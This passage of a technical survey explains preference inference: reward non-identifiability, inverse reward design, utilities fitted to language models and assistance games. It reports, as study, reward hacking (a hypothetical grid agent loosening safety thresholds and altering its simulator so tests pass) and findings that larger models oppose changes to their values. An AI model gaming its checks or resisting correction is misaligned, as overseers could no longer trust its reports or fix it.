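Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's reward function from its negative. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

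Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three simple ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate, and a correct planner would have to reproduce their details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

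One objection is that people often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as a sensible way to pursue them. They call these normative assumptions. The Boltzmann model includes the normative assumption that β is positive. In a single choice, someone with utilities u and β = 0.2 behaves exactly like someone with utilities −u and β = −0.2, so a robot that assumes β is positive rules out the second person without evidence.

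Another reply is that many biases may result from making the best use of limited thinking time, so a theory of efficient thinking could supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution. One could also reply that their observer sees only behaviour. An observer who could examine the person's brain might find that it calculates a value for each option, which would count against a planner that ignores rewards. But that observer would still have to decide which of the brain's many calculations to call the person's goal.

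Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few modest assumptions about people, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

### Wrong models of the person

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose someone is trying to give up dessert and eats it on 20 of 30 evenings. A robot assumes she would eat it 73% of the time if she wanted it and 27% if she didn't. Each dessert multiplies the odds that she wants it by about 2.7, and each refusal divides them by the same number. After 30 evenings the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that she wants dessert.

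An error about the forager's β is less serious, because it makes the robot misjudge the scale of her rewards but not their relative sizes. An error about her discount factor is worse, because it can distort the relative sizes too. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.7 when the true value is 0.9, it values picking lightly forever at only 3.3 times the value of picking lightly for one day. When it sees her pick lightly on most days, it concludes that stripping earns her less than 3.3 times as much as picking lightly, although it earns her 5 times as much.

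Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study which errors in a model of a demonstrator still allow a sound inference. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) look for necessary and sufficient conditions that describe, for each standard model, exactly which departures from it are tolerable. These conditions apply to any algorithm that uses the model. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to eliminate wrong models or ambiguity completely, except possibly in very narrow domains.

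Researchers have also tried to improve the models of the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues added specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. Others start with a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjust it to fit the data. Both approaches still need assumptions about the planner, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

### Watching someone who is still learning

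A new subscriber to a film service may not yet know which genres she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about her preferences while she is still learning them. The observer sees what she chooses, but not how much she enjoys it.

They first assume only that her regret vanishes. Regret is the total reward she has missed by not choosing the best option every time, and it vanishes if its average per choice shrinks to zero. An observer can then simply guess that her best option is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on these guesses has a total regret at most 1 greater than hers.

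An observer can't recover a viewer's whole reward function from her choices. If she watches a thriller every night, she may love thrillers and get nothing from other genres, or she may like all genres equally. She has no regret in either case, so any guess will be far from at least one of the two reward functions, however long the observer watches her. If her streaming service runs out of thrillers, the observer won't know whether she would enjoy another genre.

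A learner reveals more if her choices become Boltzmann-rational, because she keeps choosing her less preferred options but chooses the better ones more often. Suppose β is 1 and she eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. The difference between two rewards is then the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, so thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more to her than comedies, and ln 6, or about 1.79, more than documentaries.

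Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the error of this method. If she learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option reasonably often, the observer's average error shrinks to zero. The observer must know β and fix the sum of the rewards to remove the unknown constant. They also expect that some algorithm can predict both her choice probabilities and her best option with a total error that grows only as the square root of time, but they haven't proved this.

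Unlike the first learner, the second never stops making mistakes. A person who becomes very good at choosing films stops providing evidence about the films she doesn't choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also doubt that the Boltzmann model captures human limitations, since following it perfectly would require knowing the exact value of every option.

### Watching a game

In a game, what someone does also depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose we watch two people play Matching Pennies, and each shows heads half the time. At least three sets of preferences fit:

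- The first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ.
- The first player wants the coins to differ and the second wants them to match.
- Neither player cares.

Showing heads half the time is an equilibrium in every case. If the first player were Boltzmann-rational and choosing between heads and tails alone, the same behaviour would show that she values them equally.

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium, where each player is Boltzmann-rational given how the other plays. If one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*, the payoff table contains *m* × *n* unknown numbers, but the players' behaviour gives only *m* + *n* − 2 equations. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 unknowns.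 By contrast, the choices of a person choosing alone among ten options give 9 equations for 10 unknowns, which determine the person's utilities up to an added constant that doesn't affect their choices.

One solution is to assume that the payoffs depend on a few known features, so that the observer has to find only the weight of each feature. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if and only if there are enough independent equations to determine them all. This condition can fail even with one unknown weight. In Matching Pennies, if the only unknown is how much a match is worth to the first player, and both players show heads half the time, the equations reduce to 0 = 0, which is true whatever the match is worth.

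Liao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows β. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show how to infer it along with the payoffs. The observer has to fix the overall size of the feature weights in advance. The answer is then unique if and only if Liao and colleagues' condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. If the observer fixes the wrong size, the relative weights are still correct.

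The problem is harder when the players' interests partly overlap. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) examined which reward functions fit the behaviour in such games. Without further assumptions, the behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore look only for reward functions compatible with what each agent does. They applied their method to recordings of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers.

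Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the AAMAS conference, add an assumption that makes a unique answer possible. Each agent has a reward function of its own and an altruism level λ:

agent's total reward = own reward + λ × average of the others' own rewards

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λ is willing to accept a loss to hurt others. A cook who passes onions to her partner may enjoy passing onions or may want to help. Watching her with a partner who has no use for onions can separate the two explanations.

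Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees each agent in two different groups can find each λ exactly and each agent's own reward function up to a constant, provided the groups make the game unfold in sufficiently different ways. To form the groups, it is enough to have one more agent than the game has places for.

They tested this on random three-player games with four agents, using an error scale on which random guessing scores 1. Their main method's error in λ was 0.024 with demonstrations from all four possible groups and 0.352 with the same number of demonstrations from a single group. Using all four groups helped less with another method, which assumes that agents play an exact equilibrium. Its error fell from 0.059 to 0.040.

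Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three slightly hostile chefs, two of whom work at a time. The main method used the chefs' behaviour to infer what each of them wanted, which let the researchers build AI partners with any λ they chose. Partners with a higher λ made the chefs better off, by almost as much as partners that knew the chefs' true rewards. When the partners used rewards inferred by an earlier method, a higher λ didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

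The simulated agents all followed the equilibrium model. The theory also assumes that agents know what the others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Families and old colleagues may meet the first condition, but few people meet the second.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers have also tried to infer the utility functions of trained AI models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ²:

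P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean utility of x is 1 higher than that of y and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses x about 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. As models became more capable, the utility they gave to a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

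GPT-4o had some disturbing preferences, valuing one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

The exchange rates depend on how one interprets the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which the utility of N lives in a country is *a* ln N + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, an exchange rate of ten to one means that the difference in utility between one life in each country equals the difference between one life and ten in the same country. Because the curves are logarithmic, a fairly small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate.

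Pooling the two orders can also hide inconsistency, because a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a language model must answer with a single token, its choice rule has exactly the Boltzmann form, so some utility function automatically fits for any one list of options. The test is whether the utilities stay the same when irrelevant features of the question change. The paper finds that a model can be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still fail this test.

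Later work confirms the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four domains and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, although the paper is mainly about the gap between such utilities and behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also warns that what models say they prefer often differs from what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports on choices between real tasks instead of descriptions, and again finds that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the way Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions.

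Errors in a model's choices raise the same problem as errors in a person's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences and errors together from fifteen kinds of choice task. It assumes that the model sometimes picks an option completely at random and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule. This allows for careless errors, but if a model made the same mistake every time, the method would still treat the mistake as a preference.

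Some AI agents estimate a person's utility function by asking a language model how much that person would pay for various things. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies in their answers that no single utility function could reproduce.

### Whether people have a utility function to find

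People may not have a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) bases this argument on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale. If Berlin is right, a robot can't learn the correct weights for these values, because there are none. Spizzirri concludes that assuming people have a utility function is a value judgement "disguised as a modeling choice".

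Everyone has a utility function in a trivial sense, since Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair supplies a reward function for any behaviour. But a function that rewards a person for whatever she does is no use to a robot meant to help her do better. A useful function would have to be reasonably stable, and the experiment with social security numbers suggests that some preferences aren't. If irrelevant digits change what someone will pay for chocolate, the chocolate may never have had a single value to her.

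Benavoli and colleagues propose that a robot could keep several utility functions and leave some options incomparable. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because when the robot acts, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, but objects to relying on them in autonomous systems whose actions change the world that the specification was written for.

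## Inverse reward design: the stated goal as evidence

A robot can infer what someone wants from her actions, and writing a reward function is one such action. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition. How much the robot can infer from it depends on the situations the designer had in mind when she wrote it.

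"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass, and it works well in her tests. Then the robot comes to lava, which she never thought about. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it. But if the robot knows that Alice tested it only on grass and dirt, it can work out that she might have written the same function whether or not she minded lava.

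People interpret language in a similar way. "Some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener infers this by considering what else the speaker could have said, just as the robot considers what other reward functions Alice could have written.

### The problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh and colleagues defined the reward design problem in 2010. It has four parts:

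- a true reward function, which represents what the designer wants
- a model of the world in which she expects the agent to act
- a set of proxy reward functions that she could write
- a model of the agent, which gives the probability of each course of action under each proxy

The designer has to pick the proxy that makes the agent do best by the true reward function. Singh and colleagues were interested in agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a proxy that differs from the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer is limited and may pick a bad proxy. In the inverse reward design problem, the agent knows the proxy, the designer's model of the world and the other proxies she could have picked, and has to infer the true reward function.

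They model the designer's choice with the Boltzmann formula that other researchers use for choices of action:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × V(proxy)) / Σ exp(β × V(other proxy))

V is the average true reward of the behaviour that a proxy produces in the training environment, and the sum runs over every proxy she could have written, including the one she chose. A larger β means a better designer. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

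P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × P(proxy | true reward)

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and Alice's training map has two routes to the target. One takes 4 steps, 3 of them on grass, and the other takes 6 steps on dirt. Alice's true reward gives each step on grass an extra weight of either −1 or 0, and each step on lava an extra weight of −10, 0 or +10. The robot initially treats all six combinations as equally likely. Alice has forgotten about lava, so she chooses between two proxies that both give it 0. One gives grass −1, which makes the robot take the dirt route, and the other gives grass 0, which makes it take the grass route. She chooses the first. Let β be 2.

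- If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −7. She writes this proxy with probability e⁻¹²/(e⁻¹² + e⁻¹⁴), or 0.88.
- If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is still worth −6 but the grass route is worth −4. She writes this proxy with probability e⁻¹²/(e⁻¹² + e⁻⁸), or 0.02.

Neither route crosses lava, so its weight appears in neither calculation. The six combinations end up with these probabilities:

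| | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −1 | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Grass 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The robot is now 98% sure that Alice dislikes grass, but each possible weight on lava still has a probability of one third, because the 0 she wrote for lava gave the robot no information about her preference.

### Two ways to approximate the sum

The sum in the denominator, called the normalising constant, makes the proxy evidence about whether Alice minds grass. The dirt route is worth −6 whether or not she minds grass, so the numerator is e⁻¹² in both cases. The denominators differ only because, if Alice didn't mind grass, she could have got −4 by writing the other proxy.

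The sum is easy to compute with two proxies. But a real designer has a vast number to choose from, and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one to work out how it would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample plus the reward function under consideration.

The second turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice, and infers her reward function from them. In the example, the demonstrations are two trips along the dirt route. A Boltzmann-rational traveller (now with β = 1) takes that route with probability 0.73 if she dislikes grass and 0.12 if she doesn't. Squaring these gives 0.53 and 0.014, so the robot is 97% sure that Alice dislikes grass, close to the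 98% from the full calculation. The better the robot thinks she is at writing reward functions, the more demonstrations it assumes.

### Planning for the worst case

Suppose that after training the robot must choose between a 4-step route that crosses one cell of lava and an 8-step route entirely on dirt. Under Alice's proxy the routes are worth −4 and −8, so a robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the table does the same, because the average weight on lava is still 0. Averaging over reward functions is equivalent to being certain of their mean, as with Dewey's value learner when no further evidence can arrive, and the mean doesn't show whether Alice chose a weight carefully or never considered it.

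Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It samples reward functions from its posterior (its updated probabilities) and picks the trajectory whose lowest value across the sample is highest. If some function in the sample gives lava a reward of −10, the short route's lowest value is −14 and the long route's is −8, so the robot takes the long route.

The robot can take the minimum once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. The second method is more pessimistic because it can use a different reward function at every step, but it worked substantially better in a preliminary comparison, probably because it needs fewer samples. For example, if two unfamiliar terrains each have an independent one-in-three chance of a weight of −10, a sample of ten reward functions has a 97% chance of including at least one −10 for each terrain, but only a 69%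 chance of including a single function with −10 for both.

Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward function has its zero, which averaging doesn't. Suppose one reward function values action X at 4 and action Y at 1, and a second values them at 2 and 3. X is better in the worst case, with 2 against 1. Subtracting 5 from both values on the second function doesn't change which action it favours, but the worst cases are now −3 for X and −2 for Y, so the robot picks Y. (The units of the functions matter too, as they do for averaging.)

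The robot therefore needs a reference point, some behaviour that every reward function values at zero. In the lava example dirt served this purpose, because all six combinations agreed about it. The choice has consequences. If Y is the reference point, X is worth 3 on one function and −1 on the other, and the robot sticks with Y. It would switch to X only if every function in the sample preferred X. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

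- The starting state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- The average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which make it try to repeat what it did there.
- A measure of how much reward all the available trajectories offer, which makes it look for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives on every reward function.

The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

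A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar cell holds a pot of gold, the robot considers the same weights of −10, 0 and +10 and avoids the cell too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper compared how often robots entered a lava cell, as a share of runs, when they used inverse reward design and when they took the proxy literally.

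In the simpler experiments, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. One was like Alice's case, with lava missing from training. Another tested reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high proxy reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Alice's proxy might rely on either sensor, since both gave the same behaviour in training. The worst-case planner went less often than the literal robot to cells that only one sensor registered as the target.

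The harder experiments had no indicator for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The simulated designer's intended reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear regression trained on 1,000 examples of these three terrains predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers. In another, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

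Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both the simple and the hard experiments. The regression results followed much the same pattern as the indicator results. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target, and the robot had to reason about uncertainty through a nonlinear transformation.

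The result is encouraging but narrow. The measure doesn't record whether the robot reached its target, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The designer's preferences were also simple enough for a linear reward function to fit them. If the robot had seen terrain as red, green and blue pixel values, probably no linear function would have fit those preferences well, and the inference could not have found a correct one. The Boltzmann formula also leaves out systematic errors by the designer.

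### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single proxy with a series of questions. In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the program to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she stops there. Later the program buys her an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

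Inverse reward design can't prevent this by itself, because Alice's proxy shows only that the $7 flight was the best in training. In the active version, she chooses between two reward functions that ignore layovers. The agent would book a $6 overnight flight under one and an $8 daytime flight under the other. She wants neither flight, but her answer shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

Comparisons between inferior options can provide much more information than the designer's favourite alone. If there are ten proxies and she always answers correctly, naming the best one has 10 possible results and gives about 3.3 bits. Comparing them in pairs can reveal her whole ranking, which has 10! possible orderings and gives about 21.8 bits.

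Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer the question expected to give the most information about the true reward function. They tested this with 20 features, on a choice among 100 flights and on a navigation task. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and well-chosen ones did better still. In another kind of question, the designer sets the weight of one or a few features while the others stay fixed. Questions about linear reward functions were enough to learn a quadratic one, in which features interact.

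However, questions about behaviour in the training environment can't reveal what Alice thinks of something absent from that environment. Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method can't learn the weight of lava. Their agent also plans with the average reward function, so it isn't cautious about lava either.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tries to fix both problems. The agent collects the environments it meets after deployment into batches. For each batch it selects a few questions, and a person answers each question separately for every environment. Until the agent has learned enough, it acts cautiously, either by planning for the worst case in a sample of reward functions or by subtracting the variance of the reward from its average.

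On a 12-by-12 grid, the earlier method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never found the exact reward function. With batches of five environments, the agent found it after 30 answers. With batches of ten, it needed 10 answers, all from a single question. When Liampas also introduced new features with every batch, to imitate a world with surprises, the agent needed about 40 answers.

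Cautious agents earned much less while they were still unsure. Of the methods Liampas tried, subtracting the variance once from the average gave the best balance between reward and certainty. But this rule can lead to absurd choices. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, its variance is about 67, so the agent would accept a certain loss of 60 to avoid one lava cell, even though crossing it would lose at most 10. Liampas similarly warns that an agent with a large enough penalty on variance might prefer an action it knows is harmful.

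In both studies, a program that knew the true reward function simulated the person's answers with some random error. Real designers would have to judge unfamiliar reward functions from the resulting behaviour, and Liampas's method requires them to do this for every environment in a batch.

### Capable agents and fixed proxies

The robot in Lavaland can only follow a bad route, but an agent with more power over its surroundings can do far more damage by pursuing a flawed proxy. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. These conditions require that the things the person cares about share resources, so that the agent can increase what the proxy measures at the expense of what it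 leaves out.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work out how much a designer would have to put into a proxy to make it safe. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward on outcomes. They define catastrophe by comparison with two agents that know nothing of what the designer wants:

- An agent that acts at random, such as a robot with an untrained network, probably just falls over. This is useless but harmless.
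- A very capable agent that maximises a random reward function may rearrange the whole world into something nobody wants.

A catastrophe is any result below a threshold that lies between the two. If the agent is to stay above the threshold on average, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward function:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

V is the threshold, and v is the value of maximising a random reward function, plus half its standard deviation. D is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v. It grows without limit as v approaches zero. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for.

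The factor 1/p arises because the designer writes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. If the agent can reach only one outcome in a million, she has to identify about a million safe outcomes before she can expect one of them to be reachable.

With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which isn't prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is far higher. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem's bound includes only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which are far fewer than a full description needs if many outcomes are safe.

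The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The formula stays the same, but p now refers to reaching a group. They argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This argument is less convincing than the theorem itself, because an agent that is very unlikely to be able to produce one exact history of a power grid may easily produce some history in which the lights stay on.

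In their example of how things could go wrong, an agent that manages the power grid's software gets rewards for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could penalise either trick once she had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

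Uncertainty alone doesn't exempt inverse reward design from the theorem. An agent that averages over its posterior maximises a fixed reward function, which the proof covers. Planning for the worst case may not help either. If the reference point comes from training and the sample of reward functions never changes, each trajectory has a fixed lowest reward across the sample, so the agent again maximises a fixed function. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that keep learning what the designer wants while they act. Marklund and colleagues suggest this as a way forward, so the questions that active versions of inverse reward design ask the designer seem more important than worst-case planning.

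Marklund and colleagues' other remedy is to have the agent maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from harmless baseline behaviour. Provided some harmless policies are better than others, some proxy and some strength of penalty make the agent more useful than the baseline, however little information the proxy contains. They call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that a good setting exists but don't give the designer a way to find it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a practical method for the related problem of choosing how strongly to rely on a proxy reward that steers a language model's answers after training.

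### Current systems

Inverse reward design addresses a problem that is still common. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers train large models on proxies built from human annotations, programs that check answers and the judgements of other models. Models can learn to score well on these proxies without doing what the developers wanted.

There seems to be no published test of inverse reward design itself on a current language model, though recent work such as *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites it. One obstacle is computing the normalising constant, which requires working out how the agent would behave under other proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already found this planning to be a bottleneck on small grids, and for a language model it could mean retraining the model for each proxy.

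Recent research has concentrated on writing better proxies. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write reward functions for simulated robots, watch videos of the resulting behaviour and revise the code. An earlier system that received only numerical scores had produced a humanoid that threw a package to its destination when the instruction was to push it gently. The new system corrected this, but it evaluates behaviour against a written instruction, which, like a reward function, can leave out lava.

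*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) helps people who aren't experts to list their objectives, turn them into measurable quantities, and set weights for those quantities by comparing pairs of imagined outcomes. Each comparison rules out some possible weights, and the method keeps all the rest. An agent could plan cautiously over the remaining weights, as in inverse reward design, but they would not include a weight for any quantity that nobody listed.

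## Assistance games: teaching and learning a goal at the same time

When the robot watched the forager, it assumed she was picking mushrooms for herself. But if she knows the robot is learning from her and will soon work for her, she may do better to pick in a way that shows it what she wants, even if that means picking fewer mushrooms. The robot should then interpret her actions differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching and learning as one game between a person and a robot who share a reward function. Researchers now usually call this kind of game an assistance game, and the off-switch game is a small example.

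An assistance game consists of:

- states, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and the parameter θ represents what the person wants
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor

θ is drawn at random once, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see what the other did. Both receive R, but the robot has to choose its actions based only on the states and actions it has seen.

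Sharing R avoids a flaw in plain inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is to get the person what she wants. Teaching and learning need no separate rewards, because both lead to higher reward under R. Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied machines that help people with hidden goals, but their model treated the person as part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach.

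### What the robot has to remember

Games in which cooperating players have different private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must consider everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator:

1. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ.
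2. At each step it gives the robot an action, and gives the person a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich".
3. The person applies the rule to her own θ and acts.
4. The coordinator sees her action and updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule.

Each hidden state of this POMDP combines a state of the game with a value of θ, so a game with 100 states and five possible values of θ gives 500 hidden states. The coordinator needs nothing from the past except its current probabilities for θ. It knows no more than the robot does, so the robot holds the same probabilities. The robot can therefore use them to play optimally without remembering the past actions.

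### Paperclips and staples

Suppose each paperclip is worth *w* to a person and each staple is worth 1 − *w*. The robot initially thinks every *w* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

The robot will get no more evidence, so it acts on its average estimate of *w*, as Dewey's value learner does. If that estimate is *m*, then 90 paperclips are worth 90*m* and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − *m*), while 50 of each are always worth 50. Making 50 of each is best when *m* is between 4/9 and 5/9.

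An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if *w* is below 1/2, two paperclips if *w* is above 1/2, and one of each only if *w* is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this and sees two staples estimates *w* at 1/4 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

Now suppose she knows how the robot will react, and *w* is below one half.

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items |
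|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2(1 − *w*) | 90 staples | 90(1 − *w*) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 |

By making one of each, she loses 2(1 − *w*) − 1 = 1 − 2*w* on her own items and gains 50 − 90(1 − *w*) = 90*w* − 40 through the robot. The gain is at least as large as the loss when 92*w* ≥ 41, so she should make one of each from *w* = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should do so up to *w* = 51/92. For example, at *w* = 0.49 she loses 0.02 and gains 4.1.

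A robot that expects this teaching reacts just as before. When it sees one of each, it now infers that *w* is between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of one half, so it still makes 50 of each. Both players are therefore making a best response. Teaching raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.27, because *w* is outside the interval 89% of the time. But this increase is 98% of what the pair would gain if the robot could see *w*.

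Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task in which each reward function gave random weights to 3 or 10 features of a grid. A simulated person steered first. A robot then learned from her path by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and steered from a random starting place. In one example, an expert went straight to the area of highest reward and stayed there, while a teacher visited both areas of high reward, and the robot learned much more from the teacher. Over 500 reward functions, teaching was better than expert demonstration on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true function. The robot learned best when it expected the person to be somewhat noisy. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfect behaviour, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same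 path.

The teacher in this experiment was a program that knew how the robot made its inferences. People may not know how the robot makes them, or may not try to teach at all.

### When the person doesn't follow the plan

An optimal pair of policies is the best the players could do if they agreed on a plan before the person saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. There may also be several equally good plans. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person and a robot cooking together. Soup needs one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes, and a sandwich needs two of bread and one of meat. At each step, each cook adds one unit or waits. In one optimal plan, the robot starts with meat, while the person adds tomatoes if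 she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Her waiting adds nothing to the sandwich, but it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup.

If they have two steps, other plans also work. She could add tomatoes when she wants soup and bread when she wants a sandwich, or she could add bread when she wants soup and wait when she wants a sandwich. If she follows the first plan while the robot expects the second, she adds bread for a sandwich, and the robot assumes she wants soup and adds tomatoes.

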